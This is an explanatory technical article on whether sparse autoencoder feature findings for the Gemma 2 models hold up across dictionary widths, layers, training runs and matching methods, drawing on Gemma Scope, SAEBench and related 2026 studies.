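# Stability of Gemma 2 feature findings across dictionary widths, layers and training runs

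## What is a feature finding about Gemma 2, and which dictionaries exist to recheck it?

Gemma 2 is a family of language models that Google released in 2024 with freely downloadable weights. It comes in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. Each size has a base model, which only continues text, and a chat model, which Google trained further to follow instructions. The technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), covers both. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but they matter to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because of the tools available for them. The main set of tools is Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of free sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2024) announced on 31 July 2024.

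A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites one of a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, its dictionary. Researchers search the list for an entry that corresponds to some concept, then claim, for example, that Gemma 2 represents this concept at this layer and that the representation affects its output. Any such claim depends on a dictionary trained from one random starting point, at one size and one sparsity. Researchers can test whether a different dictionary would lead to the same claim, if a suitable one exists.

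### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

Gemma 2 has 26 layers in the 2B model, 42 in the 9B and 46 in the 27B. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. In the 2B model the residual stream has 2,304 entries, and a single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. SAEs are based on the hypothesis that the vector is a sum of meaningful directions, and that the model has many more than 2,304 of these directions but uses only a few at any one token.

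Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set up the SAE as follows. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $n$ entries. An encoder turns it into $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and a decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

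$M$ is the width of the dictionary. Entry $i$ of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of latent $i$, and column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for this learned entry and "feature" for the concept that the model is supposed to represent. The distinction is useful because people disagree about whether latents correspond to features.

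The function $\sigma$ makes most of the entries zero. In Gemma Scope it is the JumpReLU:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{z} \odot H(\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\theta})$$

Here $H$ is 1 where its input is positive and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and each latent has its own learned threshold in $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. If a latent's threshold is 2, an encoder value of 1.9 gives an activation of zero, while a value of 2.1 passes through as 2.1. Training minimises

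$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents and charges a price $\lambda$ for each. Averaged over tokens, that count is the dictionary's L0, so a higher $\lambda$ gives a lower L0, that is, a sparser dictionary and a rougher reconstruction. (The count jumps rather than changing smoothly as a threshold moves, so ordinary gradients are useless for training the thresholds, and Lieberum and colleagues substitute an estimated gradient.)

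This loss measures how accurately the dictionary reconstructs activations and how few parts it uses, not whether those parts are meaningful, so quite different lists of directions might do about equally well. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives an explained variance of 0.75 for a much-used dictionary of the 2B model, at layer 12 with 16,384 latents. Replacing the true activation with the reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss only from 2.94 to 3.05, so most of what the dictionary drops matters little for predicting the next token, though it may still matter for a particular behavior.

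### How a finding comes about

Suppose a researcher suspects that the 2B model represents whether a text is about medicine. She writes a set of medical prompts and a matching set on other subjects, runs both through the model, and passes the layer 12 activations through one dictionary. Her candidate is the latent whose mean activation on the medical prompts most exceeds its mean on the others. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, selects latents by the same rule when testing how well a dictionary isolates a known concept, such as a profession or a programming language.

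The rule always selects a latent, so its selection should be treated with some caution. On the benchmark's classification tasks, the best single latent of the layer 12 dictionary reaches an average accuracy of 0.76, according to Neuronpedia. The best single entry of the raw activation reaches 0.65, and a classifier that uses the whole activation reaches 0.95. So one latent typically captures much of a concept but still misses a good part of it. The rule also favours latents with large activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found across hundreds of SAEs that the latents which make up the largest share of the total activation are generally harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

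Next she reads the candidate's label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, has a page for each latent with sample texts, the output tokens it promotes, and a label, which is a short description generated by another language model. These labels are rough. For example, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini labeled latent 12649 of the layer 12 dictionary "the word 'of' in various contexts", but the latent is active on only 0.074 percent of tokens. "Of" is far more common than that in English, so the label is at best too broad.

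Finally she steers. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the output towards the supposed concept, and a negative one pushes it away. A variant called clamping sets the latent's activation to a chosen value whenever it fires. Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, clamp biology latents to negative values to test whether the model loses dangerous biological knowledge but keeps the rest. If our researcher's model starts talking about symptoms and dosages when she adds $\mathbf{d}_i$, she has evidence of a causal effect, which a difference in means alone cannot provide. But this is better evidence about the direction than about the latent, because a vector at a small angle to $\mathbf{d}_i$ would push the output in much the same way, whether or not any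 dictionary contains it.

She can now make three claims: that a latent for medicine exists, that a certain direction in the residual stream carries medical content, and that pushing along it changes what the model writes. Each can fail without the others. In a wider dictionary, the medicine latent may have split into several narrower ones, such as drugs and surgery (feature splitting). Her latent is then gone, but the directions that replaced it still span much the same content, and the claim about behavior may still hold. Alternatively, a second dictionary may contain a similar latent that has no effect when she steers with it. A recheck repeats the finding with one choice changed, and it is informative only if one knows which of the three claims it tests.

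### The Gemma Scope inventory

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. Each combination of model, site, layer and width has several versions at different sparsities, so more than 2,000 SAEs can be downloaded. The table follows their inventory. Layer numbers start at 0, and labels such as 16k and 1M are rounded powers of two (16,384 and 1,048,576).

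| Model | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 16k | all layers | all layers | all layers | 4 billion |
| | 65k | all layers | all layers | all layers | 8 billion |
| | 32k, 131k, 262k, 524k | – | – | layer 12 | 8 billion |
| | 1M | – | – | layers 5, 12, 19 | 16 billion |
| 9B base (42 layers) | 16k | all layers | all layers | all layers | 4 billion |
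| | 131k | all layers | all layers | all layers | 8 billion |
| | 32k, 65k, 262k, 524k | – | – | layer 20 | 8 billion |
| | 1M | – | – | layers 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion |
| 27B base (46 layers) | 131k | – | – | layers 10, 22, 34 | 8 billion |
| 9B chat (42 layers) | 16k | – | – | layers 9, 20, 31 | 4 billion |
| | 131k | – | – | layers 9, 20, 31 | 8 billion |

The gaps in the release limit which rechecks are possible without training a new dictionary. A finding made with a 16k dictionary at layer 15 of the 2B model can be rechecked at 65k, but a recheck at 1M would require training one. The nearest 1M dictionaries are at layers 12 and 19, so using them would change the layer as well as the width. A finding at layer 12 could be tested at seven widths. The 27B model has only one width at each covered layer, so the release only allows rechecks at a different sparsity or across three widely spaced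 layers.

Dictionaries are also scarce for chat models. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on chat-model activations only for the 9B, at three layers. Studies of refusal or other chat-model behavior therefore often have to use a dictionary trained on the base model. Some evidence supports this. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted both kinds into the 9B chat model while it processed its own answers, the base dictionaries raised the prediction loss only slightly more than the chat ones did, though the gap in reconstruction error was larger. They guess that chat training mostly reweights features the base model already had and adds a few new ones with little effect on next-token prediction. A researcher studying chat behavior may well be looking for one of those new features.

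### What else changes along with the width

Lieberum and colleagues built dictionaries of several widths at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model so that people could study how dictionaries of different sizes relate. This set is the best resource of its kind for these models, but its dictionaries differ in more than width.

A latent in a 16k dictionary may have no counterpart at 1M, and any of three differences between the dictionaries could explain this. The 1M dictionary has 64 times as many latents, it trained on 16 billion tokens rather than 4 billion, and it used a different range of sparsity penalties. Lieberum and colleagues used matching values of $\lambda$ only from 16k to 524k. The cleanest comparison available is across the five widths from 32k to 524k, which each trained on 8 billion tokens with the same penalties. This excludes the popular 16k dictionaries, because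 they trained on 4 billion tokens.

The effect of the token counts is hard to judge. Karvonen and colleagues scored two types of 16k dictionary at intervals during a training run of 500 million tokens and found that many of their metrics had made most of their total change by 50 million. Four billion is well past that. But the metrics are averages over a whole dictionary, and an average can stabilize while individual latents are still changing. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that longer training may help, especially for wide dictionaries.

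The Gemma Scope dictionaries also did not all train on the same data, or in the same order, as Lieberum and colleagues point out. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk to avoid recomputing them, and many training jobs read from shared servers. Wide dictionaries train more slowly than narrow ones, and some jobs crashed or had to wait. A job that fell behind could pick up its missed batches later, when the server went through the data again. This is probably the mildest of the confounds, since all the data came from the same distribution of text, but it means that no two Gemma Scope dictionaries are certain to differ in only one respect.

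If a latent persists from 16k to 1M despite the extra tokens, different penalties and different data order, the finding is stronger because it held up under several changes at once. But if the latent disappears, we can't tell which of those changes was responsible.

### Did anyone train the same dictionary twice?

The most basic recheck compares dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point, but Gemma Scope does not provide any. Lieberum and colleagues describe no second run for any setting in the main text or appendices, and the several dictionaries they provide for each setting differ in sparsity penalty. An obvious reason is the compute required, since the suite took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 to cover every layer and site.

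Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the download repository for the 2B model's residual stream dictionaries, lists two L0 values at layer 2 that are nearly the same, 141 and 142, with upload dates about a month apart. These are more likely one dictionary under two names than two training runs. The repository normally has about five well-separated sparsities per setting. At layer 10 and width 16k, for example, the L0 values are 21, 39, 77, 166 and 395. Measured L0 depends on the sample of text, and the layer 12 dictionary that Google files under L0 82 comes out at 80.47 on Neuronpedia. Layer 10 also has one folder that Google uploaded earlier than the others, but no other folder there has nearly the same L0. Comparing the two layer 2 weight files would take minutes and show whether they are the same dictionary.

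The SAEBench dictionaries can give the same false impression, since each setting has six of them, in folders numbered by "trainer". Karvonen and colleagues explain that the six target different sparsity levels (L0 of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640) and that they held everything else fixed, including the order of the training data. They don't mention varying the seed. This design is cleaner than Gemma Scope's for testing sparsity or architecture, but it can't test whether retraining produces the same latents.

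### Dictionaries from other groups

What the 2B model does have is a fair number of dictionaries that other people trained independently, by other recipes.

SAEBench is the largest source and has two generations. The current suite, from January 2025, has 126 dictionaries for Gemma 2, all on the residual stream at layer 12. They cover seven SAE types, including a JumpReLU version, at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, with six sparsities for each type and width. The earlier generation came out with a blog post in December 2024. It includes standard ReLU dictionaries and TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of latents active at each token. Its files include canrager's *saebench_gemma-2-2b_width-2pow14_date-1109* at 16k and a companion repository at 65k.

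One conclusion reversed between the two generations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first reported in the post that standard ReLU dictionaries suffered relatively little from feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its role. When they retrained with an improved recipe, the same type had the most absorption of any they tested. In an update to the post, they attributed the first result to a large share of dead latents, which never fire. The result concerned dictionaries, not Gemma's behavior, but it shows how much a published conclusion can depend on a training recipe.

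The closest public equivalent to a repeat of a Gemma Scope run is probably the SAEBench JumpReLU dictionary at layer 12, with width 16k and a target L0 of 80. Its Gemma Scope counterpart has the same site, layer, width and activation function, and a similar L0 of 82. But SAEBench trained on the Pile, a public text collection, while Gemma Scope used the kind of text that Google used to train the first Gemma. SAEBench also used only 500 million tokens, an eighth of Gemma Scope's 4 billion, and a learning rate about four times as high.

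Away from layer 12, the main independent SAEs are David Chanin's, which Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page lists as an April 2025 release. They are Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first few latents reconstruct the activation by themselves before later ones add detail. This makes general concepts less likely to break up. Each SAE has 32,768 latents and was trained on 750 million tokens of the Pile, and the set covers 25 of the 26 layers. Chanin released two versions for each of those layers. The second switches to a slightly different reconstruction loss partway through training, and Chanin sees little practical difference between the two. Comparing them would give a rough stability test at almost any depth, but because they also differ in loss, a strict test would need to remove that difference. They are the obvious SAEs to try next for the layer 15 finding, which Gemma Scope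 can recheck only at 65k.

Transcoders are sparse dictionaries trained to predict a model component's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Gemma Scope includes one suite of them, for the MLPs of the 2B base model. Neuronpedia also hosts transcoders by Hanna and Piotrowski from August 2025, made for tracing how latents in different layers influence one another, and an October 2025 release called Temporal Feature Analysis, by Lubana, Rager, Hindupur and colleagues. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* is less like an SAE. It is a dictionary fitted on one million tokens using independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals. According to its documentation, component numbers are specific to one layer and one fit. Latent numbers in Gemma Scope are also specific to one dictionary, so latent 12649 at 16k and latent 12649 at 65k are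 unrelated.

According to Google's *Gemma Scope* page, the newer suite, Gemma Scope 2, is for Gemma 3, a different family of models. It therefore adds no dictionaries for rechecking findings about Gemma 2. Researchers can use it to test whether a Gemma 3 model has a similar feature, but not whether a Gemma 2 finding depended on the dictionary.

### What the browser shows by default

Gemma 2 has so many dictionaries that defaults determine which ones people use, and those defaults have tended to be 16k. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* landing page identifies the dictionary in the interactive Neuronpedia demo as layer 20 of the 2B model, 16k, L0 71. An explainer by Google PAIR, a research group at Google, maps the 16,384 latents of "Gemma Scope" as though there were only one such set. In a 2025 version of Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b* page, the search for latents active on a piece of text was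 preset to the 16k residual stream dictionaries. Defaults also change, and by June 2026 the 2B page opened on a dictionary from another release, a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of several layers at once.

Users can get a default sparsity without noticing. Neuronpedia's name "12-gemmascope-res-16k" gives the layer, site and width but not the sparsity, and refers to the dictionary with an L0 of 82. The 1M dictionary has an L0 of 107, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m*, so switching width in the browser also changes the sparsity. For the 9B model at layer 0 and 131k, Neuronpedia uses an L0 of 41. SAELens, a software library for loading SAEs, similarly has a "canonical" dictionary for each layer and width, the one with L0 closest to 100. Its L0 is 77 at layer 10 and 16k, and 128 at layer 16 and 65k, where Google's repository offers 69 and 128.

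Two teams that both accept the default are using the same dictionary, with the same gaps and accidents of training, so their agreement is not an independent check of it. Neuronpedia's latent pages don't compare dictionaries either. For example, the similar latents listed on the page for latent 12649 come from that latent's own dictionary. A paper that gives its source only as "Gemma Scope, residual stream, layer 10, 16k" doesn't identify a single dictionary, since five fit that description.

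## When does a finding count as the same in another dictionary?

Suppose the researcher with the medicine latent now looks for her finding in the 65k dictionary for the same layer. The right rule for deciding whether it is there depends on which of her three claims she wants to test.

### Three levels of claim

The narrowest kind of finding is the latent claim, for example "latent 4,021 detects medical text". Taken literally, it concerns one dictionary, and a researcher can test it on new text alone. But people who make such claims usually mean that other dictionaries contain a similar latent. To recheck that in the 65k dictionary, the researcher has to find a specific latent there that has a similar decoder direction and fires on the same text.

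The direction claim is that the model has a direction, or a low-dimensional subspace, that carries medical content. To confirm this in a second dictionary, it is enough that a few latents together span the old direction and that the activation's component in that span still separates medical text from other text. No single latent has to match. A method that uses no dictionary could also confirm the claim.

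The behavior claim is that the model writes about dosages *because of* this representation. A model can represent something without using it, so only an intervention can recheck this claim. She has to add or remove whatever feature or features represent medicine in the second dictionary and see the same change in the output at a comparable strength. A control, such as a random direction of the same length, should have less effect.

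If the latent claim fails, the other two may still hold, because the same activations can be written as sums of different parts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained SAEs from several random starting points on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although in similar tests the runs agreed on the shared subspace better than chance. With so many features in two dimensions, many sets of directions reconstruct the data about equally well, so each run ends up with a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this is one way latents can be unstable, and that they haven't shown it explains every unstable latent in a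 real model.

### Matching by direction

The simplest rule compares decoder directions. Latent $i$ has a matching latent in the second dictionary if

$$\max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) \ge \theta$$

where $\mathbf{d}'_j$ are the second dictionary's decoder directions. Gerasimov and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.7. With $N$ further training runs, the share of runs in which latent $i$ passes is its reappearance rate:

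$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}) \ge \theta\right\}$$

A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above what random directions reach in the 2,304 dimensions of the 2B model's residual stream. Cosines between random directions there have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, about 0.02, and the best match among 16,384 random directions reaches only about 0.08. Real activations don't fill all those dimensions evenly, so the realistic chance level is somewhat higher. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) therefore reports every score next to the score of random dictionaries. In training runs with little compute, the reconstruction could look converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5 percent of the random level.

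Under this rule, several old latents can share one match. The alternative is a one-to-one assignment $\pi$, which gives each latent its own partner and makes the sum of the cosines as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the assignment into a score for a whole dictionary, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with $M$ latents each,

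$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

A score of 1 means that the two dictionaries contain the same directions in a different order. (The absolute value also lets a direction match its exact opposite. That is odd for Gemma Scope, whose latents never have negative activations, so that opposite latents add opposite content.)

Here is a small case in which the two rules disagree. Each dictionary has three latents in three dimensions. The first has the directions $\mathbf{a}_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $\mathbf{a}_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $\mathbf{a}_3 = (0, 0, 1)$. The second has $\mathbf{b}_1 = (0.96, 0.28, 0)$, $\mathbf{b}_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{b}_3 = (0, 0, 1)$. All have length 1, so the cosines are just the dot products:

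| | $\mathbf{b}_1$ | $\mathbf{b}_2$ | $\mathbf{b}_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{a}_1$ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathbf{a}_2$ | 0.936 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $\mathbf{a}_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the highest-cosine rule and a threshold of 0.7, all three latents of the first dictionary have a match, and two of them match $\mathbf{b}_1$. A one-to-one assignment can use $\mathbf{b}_1$ only once. The assignment with the highest total cosine (0.96 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.56) pairs $\mathbf{a}_2$ with $\mathbf{b}_2$ at 0.6, which is below the threshold. If $\mathbf{a}_2$ is the medicine latent, the latent claim therefore passes under the highest-cosine rule and fails under one-to-one assignment. The PW-MCC is 2.56/3, or 0.85, which doesn't show which latent fell below the threshold. The direction claim holds under both rules, because $\mathbf{a}_2$ is almost exactly $0.833\,\mathbf{b}_1 + 0.367\,\mathbf{b}_2$.

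Such cases seem rare among dictionaries that differ only in their seed. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the highest-cosine rule with one-to-one assignment, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 percent. The choice of rule probably matters more when the widths differ. A one-to-one assignment from a 16k to a 65k dictionary leaves 49,152 of the wider dictionary's latents unmatched, and if the medicine latent has split into separate latents for drugs and surgery, at most one of them can count as its match.

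A low PW-MCC is also ambiguous. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial settings, SAEs with 160 latents were trained on data generated from 80 true features. Under the same kind of matching, the dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against one another. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones. So two runs can learn different latents even when each has recovered nearly all the true features.

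### Matching by activation and by effect

Decoder directions show what a latent adds when it fires, but not when it fires. To compare that, one runs both dictionaries on the same text and computes

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j'^2]}}$$

where $f_i$ and $f'_j$ are the two latents' activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. It is 1 if the activations are proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. Suppose that over four tokens the latent with direction $\mathbf{a}_3$ has activations 3, 0, 2, 0 and the one with direction $\mathbf{b}_3$ has 0, 4, 0, 1. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their $\rho$ is 0.

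Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two measures place no limits on each other: either can be 1 while the other is 0, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly. They also define a causal similarity. One removes each latent's contribution in turn, records how the model's output changes, and takes the cosine between the two sets of changes. If the later layers respond linearly, it is a product:

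$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho_{ij} \cdot \cos(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}'_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{J}$ is the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into a change in the output. Since a cosine is at most 1, latents that rarely fire together can't have similar effects when removed, even if their directions are parallel.

The second factor can go wrong even when two latents have nearly the same direction. Take $(1, 0.1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.1, 0)$, scaled to length 1. Their cosine is 0.98, so a direction-matching rule would pair them. But if the later layers ignore the first coordinate and respond to the second, removing one latent has the opposite effect of removing the other. This example is an exception to the usual assumption that nearby directions push the output in much the same way, but it was constructed deliberately and such cases may be rare in practice.

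An activation threshold can wrongly count a feature as lost when it has split. In Suvorikova and colleagues' idealized version of feature splitting, a parent latent splits into children that have the same direction and divide up its tokens. A child with a share $s$ of the parent's squared activation has $\rho = \sqrt{s}$. Four equal children would each have $\rho = 0.5$ and miss a threshold of 0.7, even though together they reproduce the parent exactly.

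Their proposal is to replace the yes-or-no match with shares. Each latent gets a weight, its share of the dictionary's total squared activation (its energy). A transport plan $\mathbf{P}$ then distributes the weight of every latent in one dictionary over the latents of the other, as cheaply as possible:

$$\min_{\mathbf{P}} \sum_{i,j} 2(1-\rho_{ij})\,P_{ij} + \varepsilon\,\text{KL}(\mathbf{P}\,\|\,\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{b})$$

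The rows of $\mathbf{P}$ must sum to the first dictionary's weights $\mathbf{a}$ and the columns to the second's weights $\mathbf{b}$. Each row shows where one latent's weight goes. The first sum measures how different the dictionaries are. The last term favors spreading the weight out, and the user chooses its strength $\varepsilon$.

The tests used SAEs for four small language models, none of them Gemma. In one pair of training runs, each dictionary had a latent for the words "mom", "dad" and "my". One latent gave 98.75 percent of its weight to the other, but that made up only 54.76 percent of the other's weight, so whether the two count as the same depends on which one you start from. In the larger dictionaries (3,072 and 6,144 latents), the low-energy latents that together held about 10 percent of the energy accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the difference between runs. A latent for a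 narrow concept fires rarely and is likely to be in that group, so good agreement among high-energy latents is little evidence that it is stable across runs.

The shares depend on $\varepsilon$ and on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues also say that a large share doesn't establish that two latents mean the same thing or affect the output equally. Testing whether they affect the output equally requires an intervention.

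Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did so with SAEs for two image models. Li removed a latent, separately removed its one-to-one match from another run, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}$$

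A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Of the matched pairs, 12, 41 and 70 percent passed in the three settings. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents, no pairs passed. In the 12 percent setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their decoder directions and their encoder directions both had cosines above 0.7.

The same error can be computed at the SAE's layer, without running the rest of the model. It equals $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is the ratio of the two latents' overall activation strengths. With $c$ and $\rho$ both 0.9 and $r = 1$, the error is 0.38, which clearly fails the test. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the common threshold for "the same latent", the error can't fall below 0.51 whatever the other two values are, so that threshold is far too loose to guarantee the same intervention.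 The layer-level test wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for at most 1.3 percent of pairs. The full test is still needed, because one pair passed the layer-level test comfortably but failed at the output on three separate sets of images.

Li also checked whether several latents could together replace a missing one, by fitting a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary. This rescued at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs in any setting, which is a reason not to assume that a lost latent has merely split. The result doesn't refute the direction claim, because the sum had to reproduce when the old latent fired as well as its direction. The pass rates may not apply to Gemma 2, since these were image models and the SAEs in the worst setting had 552 latents active at a time.

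A substitution test replaces the original latent with its match and changes nothing else. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses this test for matches between layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and measures the change in reconstruction and prediction loss. An average over ordinary text is a poor measure for a single finding, because if a latent fires on fewer than one token in a thousand, even a bad substitute barely changes the average. A better test would measure the behavior the finding is about, on prompts where the latent fires.

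### Look for the old latent, or repeat the search?

All these rules are ways to look for the old latent in the new dictionary. The other way to recheck a finding is to ignore the old latent and repeat the whole selection with the 65k dictionary, using the same medical and non-medical prompts, the same ranking by difference in means, and the same steering test.

Looking for a matching latent and repeating the selection can give different answers. If a researcher's medicine latent has split in the new dictionary, she may find no good match for it, while repeating the selection turns up a drugs latent that separates her prompts nearly as well. The old latent may also have an excellent match that ranks only fortieth in the new selection. The latent is then reproducible, but it stood out partly because of the particular dictionary she used first.

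Looking for the old latent in the new dictionary is the right test of a claim about that latent. For a claim about direction or behavior, repeating the selection is usually better, because it tests every step that led to the conclusion. But some latent will always rank first, so "we found a medicine latent at 65k too" means little unless the researcher decided beforehand what would count as failing to find one, such as an accuracy below some value on new prompts. The researcher should also report how the new top-ranked latent compares with the old one in direction and activation, which takes little extra work once both have been identified.

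### What the size of the search does

One 16k residual stream dictionary for each layer of the 2B model gives 26 × 16,384 = 425,984 latents. Suppose a researcher is looking for a medical latent, and each latent unrelated to medicine has a one-in-100,000 chance of passing her test by coincidence. Such a pass would be striking for a latent she had named in advance, but in a search through all layers she should expect about four. If she also tries the 65k dictionaries and all the available sparsities, she is searching roughly ten million latents and should expect about a hundred.

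A large search also inflates the effect she measures. If the differences in mean activation were pure noise with a normal distribution, the largest of 425,984 would typically lie about 4.7 standard errors above zero. Luck doesn't explain the whole score of a real medicine latent, but it probably raised the score of the one selected by the search, so that score will tend to drop on new prompts. A lower score in a second dictionary may therefore not be caused by the change of dictionary.

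Held-out data, meaning prompts not used in the selection, fixes both problems. Each of the four coincidences has only a one-in-100,000 chance of passing again on fresh prompts, so in practice they all disappear, and the effect measured there is no longer inflated. Suvorikova and colleagues selected the latents that contributed most to a difference between two topics on half of the documents, then estimated their contributions on the other half. Li's work shows that selected cases can look consistent across several checks and still not hold up on new data. Eight pairs gave different results in the low-compute and full tests, in the same direction, across two sets of images and both halves of each, but the disagreement persisted for only one of the eight on a third set.

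If all the medical prompts are longer than the others, or come from one template, the held-out prompts have the same flaw, and a latent for long texts will pass again. Testing new prompts on the same dictionary also can't show whether another dictionary would contain the latent. And the new prompts work only once, because if a researcher checks a latent, rejects it and moves on to the next, the held-out prompts have become part of the search.

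### How large does a difference have to be?

Suppose the medicine latent classifies 80 percent of 100 held-out prompts correctly, and its counterpart in the 65k dictionary classifies 72 percent correctly. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the first figure is 4 percentage points. If the second figure came from a different set of 100 prompts, the gap would have to be about 11 or 12 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise. Using the same prompts for both latents usually makes the comparison more precise.

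Benchmark scores have noise of their own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench five times on the same 65k Gemma Scope dictionary, at layer 12 of the 2B model, and changed only the random seed of the evaluation. Nothing about the dictionary changed, so any spread in the scores is measurement noise. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, Chanin derives the smallest difference between two single runs that one can trust at the 95 percent level:

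$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Score | Mean | $s$ | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single latent, 113 datasets (sae-probes) | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent, 5 datasets (sparse probing) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| How well labels predict firing (autointerp) | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Changing one attribute of an entity (RAVEL cause) | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
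| Removing a spurious cue, 10 latents (SCR) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Disabling one class only, 50 latents (TPP) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For the last score, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. Averaging over several seeds lowers this difference to about $2.3s$ with three seeds per dictionary and $1.5s$ with five, according to Chanin's formula. The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.

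Chanin repeated the measurement on the 16k dictionary for the same layer. On the five-dataset version, the best single latent averages 0.756 at 16k and 0.722 at 65k. This gap of 0.034 is slightly too small to trust from one run each, but it is well above the noise over five seeds. On the 113-dataset version, both dictionaries score 0.763. The gap is therefore real for those five datasets, but it doesn't justify concluding that single latents capture concepts less well at 65k.

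Benchmarks also differ in which level of claim they bear on. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the 16k dictionary among its latents, both accuracy scores and the label score stayed the same within noise. These scores depend only on when latents fire, so they can't support a claim about directions. The scores that involve an intervention fell sharply, as they should. Chanin still advises against two of these, SCR and TPP, because at some settings both get worse the longer an SAE trains, and on artificial data SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

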